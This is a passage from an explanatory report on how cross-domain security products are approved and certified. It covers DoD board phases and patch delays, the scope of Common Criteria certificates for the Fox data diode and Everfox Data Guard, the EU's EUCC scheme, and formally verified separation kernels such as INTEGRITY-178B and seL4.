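2. **Verification.** The unit designs the installation and writes a plan for the site test. If the product is new or has changed, the laboratory assessment takes place in this phase. The boards rate the anticipated risk and decide whether to allow a site test.
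3. **Validation.** The unit installs the product and conducts the site test. The support element compares the results with the predicted risk, and the boards may vote again before operation begins.
4. **Post-accreditation.** The unit patches and monitors the product, inspectors visit, and the support element reviews the installation every year.

The main application document is the Cross Domain Appendix, which the unit completes one section at a time as it moves through the phases. DISA's *DISN Glossary* describes the appendix as a record of the connection's security requirements, technical solution, testing and compliance.

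Two boards normally consider each request. The Cross Domain Technical Advisory Board (CDTAB) examines the risk rating and makes a recommendation to the DSAWG, the working group that decides most cases. Some cases go on to the department's risk committee. The CDTAB and the DSAWG each meet once a month, and the support element must request a place on the CDTAB's agenda 14 days ahead. A request that arrives a day late waits about six weeks for the following meeting. The DSAWG also rules on all high-risk requests to connect to the department's network, according to DoD Cyber Exchange.

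Even a unit with a listed product and a finished design would need about two months under these rules. It would wait two weeks for the first meeting and a month for the second, and then spend two weeks on the site test. Most units probably take much longer, because few have a design ready at the start. The site test has to fit into a 90-day window. If the department has never used the technology, or the boards have asked for extra safeguards, the unit must return to the boards after the test. For uncontroversial requests, the boards can save time by voting electronically between meetings.

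After a favourable vote, the unit still needs an authorization letter from DISA before it can switch the product on. DISA staff check that the signatures are in place, that the network diagram shows the guard under the right number, and that the network's own connection approval is still valid. Within the three-year maximum, the letter for most products lasts at most one year and depends on the annual review. The letter cannot outlast the network's approval, so if that approval lapses, the guard may have to stop operating even if it has no faults.

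### Exemptions and shortcuts

Units that want to run their own guard face the longest extra process. In October 2018 the department suspended new "point-to-point" products, which a unit buys and manages itself, in favour of shared services. A unit that still wants its own must first send a questionnaire to the providers of shared services. If none can help, or the unit disagrees with a provider that says it can, the NCDSMO decides whether the unit needs an exemption. The unit then drafts a memorandum, the support element and the NCDSMO add their recommendations, and a general, an admiral or a senior civilian signs it. All this happens before the first board meeting, and the department's risk committee makes the final decision. Access products and battlefield systems do not need an exemption.

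Joining a shared service can be much quicker. Since June 2019, DISA has offered a streamlined procedure for adding a customer to a guard that the boards have already approved. The new traffic must use the same guard, pair of networks, data types, filter versions and logging, and must add no risk beyond the original approval, so the department can rely on evidence it already has.

Some low-risk devices usually skip the second and third phases. They include products that connect only isolated networks, links that bring in satellite positioning or time signals, and one-way taps that copy traffic into a closed network for analysis. For a tap, the support element and the DSAWG's staff review test evidence that the device is one-way and check that the receiving network is isolated. Simple hardware can therefore be approved faster, at least when it carries data into a closed network that no data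 leaves. The shortcut does not apply to a diode that releases data from a classified network.

### Two to five years for a new product

Adam warned that building a new product takes two to five years and millions of dollars, which appears to be the only public official estimate of total duration. The briefing puts "at least" before the years, so it could take longer than five. Adam doesn't name the products behind the estimate, and the briefing doesn't make clear whether it includes the laboratory assessment, so it is best read as an experienced official's rule of thumb.

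X-ARBITOR's 349 days would be only the last part of such a programme, since the guard was already complete enough to test when Peraton made its first announcement. Products for weapon systems may then need more tests, because the department may require proof that the guard works with the surrounding equipment, and military vehicles and aircraft may require safety tests. These can take time even if the guard passes every security test.

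### When a patch changes the tested version

Approval applies to a particular version of a product, but software needs repairs throughout its life. The resulting delay in approving repaired versions, often called recertification lag, affects any scheme that tests products in detail.

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in a library that the planner's guard uses to open pictures. A crafted image could let an attacker take over one of the filters. The vendor repairs the library within a week and releases version 5.1 of the guard, but the laboratory tested and the DSAWG authorized version 5.0. The air base can keep running 5.0 with the known flaw, install 5.1 without approval, or block pictures until 5.1 is approved. Blocking pictures would change the configuration and might stop reports that the mission needs.

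The base cannot assume that 5.1 is better. A repair may introduce a new mistake or disable a check elsewhere in the guard, and an attacker who had broken into the vendor's network could hide a weakness in the update. These are good reasons to test patches, but the flaw may be public before testing ends, and the patch itself can help attackers locate it. Raise the Bar requires an independent second filter, which gives the base some protection in the meantime because the same picture may not defeat both filters.

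Under DISA's rules, a patch needs no new board decision if the CDTAB agrees that it is minor. The support element updates the registry and notifies the DSAWG's staff. A larger patch or a software upgrade gets a new ticket number and goes back to the boards, entering the process at the second phase. A switch to a different technology starts again at the first phase. To prevent a gap in service, the DSAWG can allow an upgraded system to operate for 30 days immediately after its site test, before the support element has reviewed the results.

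Delta tests reduce the work. The evaluators of version 5.1 would examine the new library and any other changes, but skip the hundred or so file types whose code has not changed. If they found a problem, a regression test would cover the repair. Adam lists patching among the normal activities of the fourth phase. He warns agencies that they cannot install a cross-domain product and forget about it, because operating systems and components reach the end of their lives and need to be replaced.

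Annual changes to the requirements work against these savings. If the NCDSMO revises Raise the Bar every year, as Adam states, a product that takes two to five years to build will face several revisions before a laboratory tests it against the latest one. X-ARBITOR had been on the list for less than eleven months when the NCDSMO issued version 4.1 of Raise the Bar in July 2022. Public sources do not show whether the product had to change as a result.

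It is also unclear how far new requirements apply to old code. Adam describes the delta test as covering only what the vendor has changed, which suggests that unchanged parts keep their earlier result. Owl Cyber Defense, however, tells operators that they must meet new requirements as they emerge, even after authorization. A vendor could then have to redesign a filter that has no known flaw, and the redesign would need its own test. Guidance can also lag behind the requirements, as when DISA's 2023 guide still applied the deadlines from their 2018 release to battlefield products.

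The revisions still serve a purpose, because a design that looked safe in 2018 may depend on a filtering method that attackers have since learned to defeat. Freezing the requirements would shorten the wait for vendors but leave old weaknesses in new products. A clear rule on which changes need immediate action and which can wait for the next planned upgrade would help most. The public documents make that distinction for patches but not for new requirements.

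### Other products and missing statistics

The other public cases have an end date but no start date. DISA announced the authorization for Citadel on 24 June 2025. The authorization covers a cross-domain product from Amazon Web Services that moves data between an unclassified and a classified "software factory", an online environment in which developers build and test programs. DISA did not say when it had applied, so outsiders cannot calculate how long approval took.

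According to DISA's announcement, staff often used to make such transfers by burning files to CDs and carrying them from one network to the other. Adam lists fewer leaks and infections from removable media among the benefits of cross-domain products, so slow approval can leave people using a riskier method.

ExecutiveBiz's *Forcepoint Completes NSA Security Assessment for Cross Domain Security Offerings* reports that High Speed Guard and Trusted Gateway System completed their laboratory assessments for Secret-and-below links, but it doesn't give a start date for either assessment. In August 2026 Everfox, the present vendor of High Speed Guard, reported another assessment cycle for it, so the product has been through at least two. This fits a scheme in which testing continues as long as a product is on sale.

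These cases are too few, and too dependent on what vendors choose to announce, to produce an average. Companies announce successes, but if a product failed after three years of testing, there would probably be no public record of it. The department should be able to work out typical waiting times from its SIPRNet registry, which records each connection request and the milestones it passes. Officials could also use those records to separate delays at the boards from delays caused by late paperwork.

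No such statistics appear to be public, nor does any audit of how long cross-domain approvals take. The closest official review, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025), covers commercial off-the-shelf products that go through the US Common Criteria programme, which is separate from the NCDSMO's testing.

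According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Section 1521 of the act adds mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud-hosted platforms, services and applications. A cloud service such as Citadel might benefit, but its cross-domain component may not, because DISA's guide states that cross-domain products do not go through the department's ordinary authorization process and need their own authorization letter. The boards could therefore still take longer than the new deadlines allow.

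## What a top Common Criteria certificate covers: the Fox data diode

Common Criteria makes public much of what the NCDSMO keeps closed. For most certified products, the national schemes publish a certificate, a certification report and a security target. The security target sets out what the evaluation covers, the security claims made for the product and the assumptions behind them. The laboratory's detailed technical report stays confidential. The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, a Dutch device, is certified at EAL7, the highest level on the standard's scale, with additions, and its published documents are short enough to read closely.

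Fox Crypto, a company in Delft, developed the diode, wrote its security target and sponsored the evaluation. Riscure, a commercial laboratory in the same city, performed the evaluation. TrustCB, which runs the Dutch scheme in cooperation with the Ministry of the Interior, reviewed Riscure's conclusions and issued the certificate. None of them authorized anyone to use the diode, and TrustCB's *Certificate* (2025), the current version, expressly disclaims any endorsement or warranty.

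The developer writes the security target and, unless a protection profile fixes the requirements for that class of product, chooses which claims to make and which parts of the product to leave out. A laboratory checks that the target is complete and consistent, and then checks the product against it. A buyer who reads only the level on the certificate therefore doesn't know what the laboratory examined.

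### One metal box

van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh (2023), in *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target*, define the product as a single hardware unit in an aluminium case. It contains no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, and it has no settings. It comes in two models, for 1 and 10 gigabits per second, which differ only in speed.

Light from the sending (upstream) network enters through a fibre and strikes a photocell, which turns it into an electrical signal. The signal crosses the box and drives a light source facing the receiving (downstream) network. The downstream port cannot turn light back into an electrical signal, so nothing sent into it goes any further.

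The evaluation excludes the servers that a one-way gateway needs on each side. The diode passes on whatever arrives upstream without interpreting it, so it has still done everything its certificate covers if the receiving server loses half the weather file or the file contains a virus.

### The claim and the site's duties

The security claim is that information may flow from upstream to downstream but must not flow from downstream to upstream. Two functional requirements from the Common Criteria catalogue express this. One states the rule, and the other applies it to all information and every operation that could move it.

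The same claim serves two kinds of customer. An intelligence service puts its secret network downstream, so data can come in but not leak out. A factory puts its control network upstream, so engineers elsewhere can watch the process but can't interfere with it.

The target lists one threat: a user or program on the downstream side sends data back through the diode, by accident or on purpose. It leaves the other dangers to the site, under three assumptions:

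- The only connection between the two networks is one or more of these diodes, all pointing the same way.
- The site stores and operates the diode under the stricter of the two networks' physical security rules.
- Nobody on the downstream network can control the diode's power supply.

The power assumption guards against a leak through the upstream port. The port has two fibres because the upstream equipment needs to receive light before it will establish a link. This returning light carries no data, but if an intruder downstream could switch the diode on and off, the light would follow, and an accomplice upstream could read a message from the pattern.

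This assumption appears to be newer than the product line. The 2010 security target contains only the network and physical assumptions, according to sec-certs, a database that automatically extracts data from certification documents. Fox may have changed the hardware in a way that created the power channel, or somebody may have noticed an existing channel later.

A forgotten wireless bridge between the two networks would defeat their separation even if the diode worked perfectly. Ton (2023), in *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10*, warns that the product is "critically dependent" on its delivery process and surroundings. Departing from the installation manual invalidates the security claims. A buyer also has to take care over which version of the manual to follow, since the security target refers to version 1.1 and Ton refers to version 1.3.

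### The seven levels

An evaluation assurance level is a package of requirements for the developer's evidence and the laboratory's work. Each level includes every requirement of the level below, or a stricter version of it.

| Level | Official name | Main additions | Attacker's assumed potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Basic description of the interfaces; tests by the laboratory; search for publicly known flaws | Basic |
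| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Outline of the design; the developer's own test results; a vulnerability analysis by the laboratory | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage; security controls where the product is developed | Basic |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Complete interface specification; design broken into modules; access to source code or circuit drawings | Enhanced basic |
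| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Design in a structured notation; well-organized internals; deeper tests | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Mathematical model of the security policy; complete mapping from design to implementation; minimal complexity | High |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical specification and high-level design; tests down to the implementation; full repetition of the developer's tests | High |

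The last column comes from the vulnerability analysis, in which evaluators rate an attack by the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. EAL7 gives more certainty than EAL6 that the design is right, but evaluators assume the same attacker at both levels.

A plus sign after a level means the developer added requirements from outside the package. Fox added two. One requires a summary of how the design protects itself against tampering and bypass, and the other requires a systematic procedure for handling flaws reported after the sale.

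### What Fox had to prove

At EAL7 the developer must supply a formal model of the security policy, which states the rule in mathematical notation. Fox hasn't published its model, but the rule is simple enough to sketch. Data may flow only from the upstream port, *U*, to the downstream port, *D*, regardless of users, labels or file types. The diode obeys the rule if nothing sent into *D* changes the signals leaving at *U*.

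Fox also had to describe the interfaces and the high-level design formally, so that evaluators could check that each description agrees with the one above it. The detailed design needs only a structured notation, which is less strict, and the developer maps the design to the actual circuit and components. The certification does not require a mathematical proof that the circuit board is correct.

*Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (van der Schoot, 2018) describes an earlier evaluation of the same model. The design has just two subsystems, one for power and one for the diode. A single component enforces the one-way rule, and it is the first one a signal from the downstream side would reach.

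A proof about a design can't catch a badly soldered part, so Fox tests the design against its specification, every unit for integrity and function, and samples from each batch under abnormal operating conditions. A contractor assembles the units, and a Fox employee tests them at the contractor's site before they leave. EAL7 required Fox's tests to cover every security function, subsystem and module.

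The laboratory's attack tests were narrow. In 2018, according to van der Schoot, Riscure went through a catalogue of attacks on smart cards, found one potential vulnerability worth testing, and could not exploit it. In 2023 it spent ten days on tests, all of perturbation attacks, which disturb a device to try to make it misbehave. The evaluators also measured how much of a signal from the downstream receiver could reach the power supply. Ten days is more reasonable for a box with one function and no software than for a guard that handles 140 file types, for which it would be very little.

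The summary of Ton's report states that the laboratory reused results from earlier evaluations, but a later section states that it reused none. EAL7 requires "complete" independent testing, yet both Ton and van der Schoot write that the evaluators reproduced "a selection" of the developer's tests. These discrepancies may be errors left over from a template. They don't reveal a weakness in the diode, but outsiders can't resolve them without the confidential technical report.

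The step up to EAL7 also added less assurance against attackers than one might expect from the number. sec-certs' *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, versie FFHDD2* records that an earlier model received an EAL4 certificate in September 2009, with the vulnerability analysis already raised to the highest grade, which assumes an attacker of high potential. Nine months later a version of that model, FFHDD2+, was certified at EAL7. The two certificates had the same vulnerability requirement and differed mostly in formal descriptions, design evidence and test coverage.

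### A guard at EAL4

Everfox Data Guard is a transfer guard for automated flows of structured data. It has an Italian certificate at EAL4, with an added requirement for procedures on reporting flaws. Everfox's *Data Guard v4.0.0.2 Security Target* (2026), which the consultancy Corsec wrote for the company, makes a useful comparison with the Fox target:

| Point | Fox diode | Everfox Data Guard |
|---|---|---|
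| What counts as the product | One hardware unit without software | Software only; the server and operating system are outside |
| Main claim | No data can flow from downstream to upstream | Data flow only as the administrators' rules allow |
| Functional requirements | 2 | 17 |
| Threats | 1 | 4 |
| Outside attacker | High potential | Low skill, limited resources, low motivation |
| Assumptions about the site | 3 | 7 |
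| Settings | None | Administrators write and import the filtering rules |
| Left out of the evaluation | The servers on each side | Filters for XML and JSON, two commercial filtering plug-ins, updates, backup, account lockout and other features |

Suppose the air base buys Data Guard to release the planner's report. An administrator writes a program in Lua, a scripting language, that sets which messages the guard passes. The certificate covers the engine that runs this program but not the program itself, so if the administrator writes a rule that lets every message through, the guard will still meet its security target. If the report is in XML, a common format for structured data, and the base uses the vendor's XML filter, the certificate doesn't cover that filter either.

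The guard also relies on Red Hat Enterprise Linux to keep its processes apart and to authenticate administrators. Separation between filters distinguished the better of the two imaginary guards described earlier. Here that separation comes largely from the operating system, which is classed in the target as part of the surroundings. Under the target's assumptions, the operating system is trustworthy and administrators are competent and not hostile.

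*Everfox Data Guard v4.0.0.2* (2026), a report by the Italian certification body OCSI, describes the tests. Of the five the developer planned, one only set up the evaluated configuration and one covered the rules on data flow. The laboratory, CCLab in Hungary, examined these tests and added three of its own, which checked that a disabled user could not log in, that remote login stayed off until somebody configured it, and that new accounts and password changes worked. The report describes no laboratory test that sent malformed messages to the filtering engine. CCLab also searched for publicly known vulnerabilities and analyzed the documentation for new ones. It concluded that the product resists an attacker of "enhanced basic" potential, two grades below the one assumed for the diode.

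None of this makes Data Guard a poor product. NATO's *Everfox Data Guard 780* lists it as approved for the alliance's lowest classified level. That approval is separate from the certificate. A buyer who saw only "EAL4+" might wrongly think that the laboratory had tested the filters against attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

### Why the filter can't follow the diode

Proving that a guard never releases a secret would require a mathematical definition of a secret, and none exists for the planner's report. Whether a paragraph is Secret depends on what it means and what the reader already knows, and the same words may be harmless in another report. The diode avoids this problem because its rule does not depend on content.

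A guard's developer could choose a narrower claim, for example that every released message has exactly the permitted fields and that each number is within its range. A formal proof of that claim is conceivable for a weather message in a fixed format. The proof would still have to cover the code that reads the message, and it would depend on the operating system and processor working correctly. Developers have brought small parts of such systems, such as separation kernels, to high assurance levels. But a guard for Office documents has far too much code, and too vague a goal, for such a proof.

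EAL7 for a diode and EAL4 for a guard are not directly comparable. The diode's evaluators checked a narrow set of security claims very thoroughly, while the guard's evaluators checked a broader set less thoroughly, in an evaluation that excluded much of the filtering.

### The Arbit diode

Another company, Arbit Cyber Defence Systems of Denmark, has announced that its data diode completed a full recertification at the top level, EAL7, with additions. The German laboratory TÜViT did the evaluation, and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which runs the German scheme, approved it.

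This certificate is also limited in scope, because it applies to the "evaluated hardware platform". Arbit says it develops and maintains the accompanying software in controlled facilities at its headquarters, but a customer shouldn't assume that the software has the same assurance level. In the announcement, Arbit also advertises one-way transfer with "no covert channels". Fox can make a similar claim only if the site controls the power supply, so a buyer should check Arbit's security target for comparable assumptions. The announcement lists none, and it has no date from which to work out how long recertification took.

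### Who has to accept a certificate

Governments that take part in Common Criteria have agreed to recognize one another's certificates so that a vendor needn't repeat an evaluation in every country, but the agreements cover only levels well below EAL7. TrustCB states on the Fox certificate that it is recognized up to EAL2 under the international arrangement and up to EAL4 under the European one, with the work on flaw handling also recognized under both.

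In September 2014, members of the international Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement limited recognition to EAL2 for products evaluated against the developer's own security target. They allow up to EAL4 for products that follow a collaborative protection profile, which several countries have agreed on. Under the arrangement, a government outside Europe therefore has to recognize only the parts of the Fox evaluation that EAL2 would have required. It may find the formal model and the attack tests convincing, but it has not promised to accept them.

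The European agreement, SOGIS, recognizes EAL4 for all products and higher levels only in certain technical domains. The Everfox certificate is within the European limit, but OCSI notes that the international arrangement recognizes it only up to EAL2.

Fox obtained more than one certificate for an older model. SERTIT's *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD2* (2010) records a Norwegian evaluation at EAL4 with additions, and sec-certs lists an Indian certificate from December 2012. The records don't give Fox's reasons, but they show that it went through further evaluation despite mutual recognition. National and NATO approvals for classified use are separate from these certificates.

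### The US turn to protection profiles

The United States has largely abandoned the EAL scale for commercial products. Its Common Criteria programme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), now accepts a product only if it conforms exactly to a protection profile that NIAP has approved. The profile sets out the functions a product of that class must have and the tests a laboratory must run. A vendor therefore can't leave a required function out of the evaluation, and two laboratories should reach the same result on the same product.

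The difference shows in a certificate for Adder Technology's switches, which let one keyboard and screen serve several computers. The switches followed a profile for this class of device, although Canada issued the certificate. According to sec-certs, the certificate has no EAL, and its vulnerability analysis is at the lowest grade. The evaluation was far less deep than Fox's. Yet the switches' security target covers physical tampering, replacement of the device, leftover data and failed self-tests, while Fox's target leaves physical protection entirely to the site.

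A profile suits products that many vendors make in much the same way. It is less useful for an unusual device, because a vendor whose product fits no profile has nothing to conform to. NIAP's approach also sets a common minimum, so a vendor gets no credit for demonstrating exceptional assurance. American cross-domain products go through the NCDSMO's own tests in any case, and an EAL7 certificate wouldn't put the Fox diode on the baseline list.

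### The European scheme

In the European Union, a common scheme called EUCC is replacing national ones. The European Commission set it up in Implementing Regulation 2024/482, which has applied in full since 27 February 2025. After that date, vendors could no longer start an evaluation under a national scheme that EUCC covers, but evaluations already under way had another year to finish.

Data Guard's evaluation began on 15 January 2025, about six weeks before the national schemes closed to new applicants, and OCSI issued the certificate on 23 January 2026, five weeks before the final deadline. Existing national certificates remain valid until their expiry dates, so the Fox certificate can run until September 2028.

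EUCC still uses the Common Criteria, but it groups certificates into two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high", according to the grade of vulnerability analysis. A vendor can normally get the top two grades only in a listed technical domain or under a listed protection profile. The original domains are smart cards and similar devices, and hardware with a protective security box, such as payment terminals. A diode that relies on the site for physical protection doesn't obviously belong in either. The regulation allows exceptions in justified cases, with the national authority's agreement. Fox's successor company may need an exception to renew at EAL7, unless a suitable profile is listed by then.

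An EUCC certificate normally lasts no more than five years, though a national authority can approve a longer period. The regulation also covers the problem of the repaired guard, version 5.1, that the air base can't install. A vendor can have its patching procedure evaluated along with the product. If a critical vulnerability then appears, the vendor may distribute the fix at once and submit it to the laboratory within five working days, so customers are protected during the re-evaluation. Other major changes need a new evaluation first. The regulation is clearer on this point than the public US documents on cross-domain products, but it helps only vendors who have already had their patching procedure evaluated.

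### How long evaluations and certificates last

According to the certification report, CCLab worked on Data Guard for 286 days, from 15 January to 28 October 2025. The certificate followed 87 days later, so the whole process took just over a year.

Fox's timetable is only partly public. Fox sent Riscure a version of the security target on 4 January 2023 and received its certificate on 19 September, eight and a half months later. This was a renewal, and the only changes since the previous evaluation were to documents, mechanical parts and electronic components with no security function. Even so, the diode had no current certificate for 70 days, because TÜV Rheinland Nederland's *Certificate* (2018), issued when that company ran the Dutch certification work, had expired on 11 July.

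| Product | Level | Issued | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox FFHDD2 | EAL4+ | 7 September 2009 | 7 September 2019 |
| Fox FFHDD2+ | EAL7+ | 16 June 2010 | 7 September 2019 |
| Fox FFHDD3_1/10 | EAL7+ | 11 July 2018 | 11 July 2023 |
| Fox FFHDD3_1/10, renewed | EAL7+ | 19 September 2023 | 19 September 2028 |
| Everfox Data Guard v4.0.0.2 | EAL4+ | 23 January 2026 | 23 January 2031 |

The first EAL7 certificate lasted more than nine years before it was archived. It ended on the same day as the EAL4 certificate for the earlier version, which suggests that the scheme treated it as an upgrade and didn't start a new validity period. Newer certificates last five years, and US certificates are even shorter. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows one for a Nokia router that ran for two years, from September 2023 to September 2025.

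TrustCB reissued the current Fox certificate in December 2025 to correct the company name to Sentyron. The expiry date and the underlying evaluation did not change, so a recent certificate date doesn't necessarily mean the product was tested recently.

An expiry date is also a poor guide to when a product needs reassessment. Ton advises customers to decide for themselves how soon they need one, since attack methods improve. OCSI tells buyers of Data Guard to keep checking for new vulnerabilities and to ask whether any update has been evaluated.

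### Paperwork and frozen versions

Critics have long complained that Common Criteria rewards vendors for producing documents, and the Data Guard report gives them some support. Only five of CCLab's 25 verdicts concern tests or vulnerability analysis. The other 20 cover the security target, design documents, manuals and the developer's working procedures. A company can hire a consultancy to write much of this material, as Everfox did, and the writing may not change the product.

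Defenders reply that evaluators need the documents to analyze the design, and that a developer who has to write down how each part enforces the policy may notice a flaw before any evaluator does. Fox's most useful document may be the list of assumptions, from which a site can learn that the power supply can leak information. Few buyers would have guessed that. The argument is convincing for a small device with a precise claim, but weaker for the guard, because much of its documentation describes an engine and leaves out the filters that customers buy the guard for.

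The other complaint is that certification freezes a product at one version. The certified build of Data Guard dates from November 2024, more than 14 months before its certificate, and is still labelled as a Forcepoint product, its brand when the evaluation began. OCSI's *Certification Report Forcepoint Data Guard v3.0* (2020) covers the previous certified version, so customers who insisted on certified software would have waited more than five and a half years for the next certified version. The new certificate runs until 2031, but Red Hat plans to end regular maintenance of the required operating system in 2029. Long before then, a careful administrator will have installed patches that CCLab did not evaluate.

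One can argue that a certificate should apply only to what the laboratory examined, but the administrator then faces the same dilemma the air base faced over version 5.1. The dilemma doesn't arise with the Fox diode because it has no software to patch.

Certificate data can't yet show whether high levels make cross-domain products safer. sec-certs compares certified products with public records of vulnerabilities and finds none for the older Fox diode. But it also found no entry for the diode in the product catalogue it relies on for the comparison, so it would probably have missed any flaw. High levels have not prevented serious mistakes in other products. In 2017, researchers disclosed that security chips from Infineon, some of them certified at EAL5 or above, had been generating encryption keys that an attacker could break. Those chips had to perform complex cryptography, whereas a diode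 only has to block a signal, so their failure is more relevant to buyers of guards than to buyers of diodes.

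## Formally verified separation kernels: INTEGRITY-178B and seL4

A software guard, such as Everfox's Data Guard, which runs on Linux, is only as secure as the software underneath it. The kernel, the core of an operating system, has complete control over the processor and memory. An attacker who takes over the guard's picture filter with a crafted image can use it to call kernel services. A flaw in any of those services could give the attacker control of the kernel, and with it every other filter and both network connections. A general-purpose kernel has millions of lines of code that could contain such a flaw.

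A separation kernel is much smaller than a conventional operating system kernel. It divides one computer into isolated partitions, controls all data flow between them and does little else. File systems, network software and most device drivers run inside the partitions without special privileges, so a flaw in one of them endangers only that partition and those it may send data to. The kernel can be short enough for people to examine every line, and sometimes to prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

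The NSA attributed much of the interest in separation kernels to designers of embedded equipment, who could cut size, weight and power by handling several classification levels on a single processor.

### A guard in three partitions

Suppose the air base builds the guard for the planner's report on one processor with three partitions. High runs the network software for the Secret network, Low runs the network software for the lower one, and Filter runs the checks. The designer writes a configuration that permits only two flows, from High to Filter and from Filter to Low. The report then crosses in four steps:

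1. High receives the report and writes it to an area of memory that Filter can only read.
2. The kernel stops High when its time slice ends and runs Filter, which checks the report's structure, label and wording.
3. If the report passes, Filter copies it to another area, which Low can only read.
4. The kernel runs Low, which sends the report out.

The processor checks every memory access against tables that the kernel controls, and High has no access to the memory that Low reads. An attacker who takes over High can send Filter as many bad reports as they like but can't go around it. In Raise the Bar's terms, the kernel makes the filter non-bypassable and ensures that High's data always go through it. The kernel does not make the filter correct. If Filter overlooks a Secret paragraph, the paragraph reaches Low even though the kernel has worked as intended.

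The Australian research institute NICTA (2013) presented its work on seL4 using a similar arrangement, with a malware filter between an internet partition and a work partition.

### The isolation property

One partition's actions must not affect what another partition observes, even indirectly, unless the policy permits a flow between them. For example, if High could use up memory that Low also needs, Low's requests would succeed or fail depending on High's behaviour, and High could send Low a message one bit at a time without sharing a file.

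Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, gave a formal definition, which a simplified version can illustrate. It compares two possible states of the whole machine, *s* and *t*. Let view(*p*, *s*) stand for everything that partition *p* can read in state *s*, let *r* be the partition that is running, and let *s*′ and *t*′ be the states after *r* has had its turn. For every partition *p* and every pair of states the machine can reach, if

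- view(*p*, *s*) = view(*p*, *t*),
- view(scheduler, *s*) = view(scheduler, *t*), and
- view(*r*, *s*) = view(*r*, *t*), which is necessary only where the policy lets *r* send to *p*,

then view(*p*, *s*′) = view(*p*, *t*′).

Suppose *p* is Low and High is running. The planner's report contains a Secret paragraph in state *s* but not in *t*, and everything Low can read is the same in both. High may not send to Low, so the last condition doesn't apply, and Low's view must still be the same in both cases after High's turn. This means Low can't detect anything High did. When Filter runs, Low's view may change, but only in ways that depend on what Filter, Low and the scheduler already held.

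The condition on the scheduler ensures that the same partition is running in both cases with the same time left. Under seL4's partition scheduling, partitions take turns on a fixed timetable that isn't secret from any of them, so the order of turns can't pass information between them.

If the property holds for every turn, it holds for any number of turns, and High's information can reach Low only through Filter. Computer scientists call this intransitive noninterference, because permission to send from High to Filter and from Filter to Low does not imply permission to send directly from High to Low.

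### Three years for INTEGRITY-178B

INTEGRITY-178B is a real-time operating system for aircraft, made by Green Hills Software. It was the first separation kernel to pass an evaluation against the Separation Kernel Protection Profile, the US government's requirements for separation kernels in the most hostile environments. The Information Assurance Directorate, the part of the NSA that protected government systems, published the final version of the profile in 2007 as *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness*.

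Green Hills Software (2005) announced on 29 August that the evaluation was under way. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008), the laboratory, run by the contractor SAIC, finished its work in April 2008, the NSA finished its attack tests in August, and NIAP dated its report 1 September. The process therefore took at least three years, and the final version of the profile did not exist for almost two of them. The standard evaluation methods also lacked procedures for many of the profile's requirements, so SAIC had to develop its own and have NIAP's validators approve them.

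The profile required a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal demonstration that the design agreed with it, but no proof about the code. As Murray and colleagues point out, even the strictest Common Criteria levels don't require one, and earlier information-flow proofs covered a model abstracted from the kernel by hand. Confidence that the code matched the model had to come from review and testing.

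Green Hills's automated tests exercised every instruction and branch in the code. SAIC ran the entire suite and read the source code of the tests. It added only a few tests of its own, mostly to check that the configuration tools would not lead a designer into a dangerous mistake. An NSA team then attacked the kernel, using both its own tools and the kind SAIC had used, and concluded that the kernel could resist an attacker with high attack potential.

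The result applied to one version of the software on one circuit card with one model of PowerPC processor. It did not cover device drivers, and it assumed that a trained and trusted person would write the configuration.

SAIC, the laboratory that evaluated INTEGRITY-178B, found that the product met the protection profile but did not technically satisfy any EAL, because the profile replaced many standard requirements with its own. The kernel's reputation is nevertheless based on a rating of EAL6 with additions, and NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a later version lists the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness".

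NIAP wrote that the kernel could eliminate most covert channels, the indirect signals that the isolation property is meant to exclude, and reduce the rest below any desired bandwidth, though with reduced performance. But a customer who needed a specific limit would have to do further analysis, and Green Hills did not normally give customers its own report on covert channels, though it offered help under contract. The evaluation also assumed that programs in the partitions were trustworthy enough not to exploit the remaining channels, which is hard to assume of network software that an attacker may take over.

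### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

A newer version of the kernel went through the same process. In 2008, NIAP had written that the card drew power from the computer's internal bus but did not depend on the bus, or on other devices attached to it, for its security. *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (NIAP, 2011) warned that users might have to trust some of those devices. NIAP attributed this to the way the bus hardware works but gave no details. A likely explanation is direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor. The card and processor models had not changed, so the evaluators had probably come to understand the hardware better.

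The NSA withdrew the profile later in 2011. The agency explained in a web notice, *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations*, that existing evaluations had revealed problems with scalability, cost, complexity and maintaining assurance in applying the profile to complex commodity platforms. An office workstation has several processor cores, a graphics card and a large amount of built-in software from different suppliers, any of which might provide a way around the kernel. Manufacturers also replace models far more often than every three years.

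Maintaining assurance was possible for simpler equipment. In July 2009, NIAP extended the first certificate to a different processor board, for the F-35 fighter, according to sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel*. The certificate expired in July 2012.

Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020) reports that, despite the withdrawal, the NSA still considered separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems" and told industry to keep referring to the profile. However, the agency would no longer support certifying operating systems by themselves and would instead examine the evidence for a complete system in its environment. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the profile, had evidently expected it to remain in use longer, as they had just published corrections and explanations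 for future users in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*.

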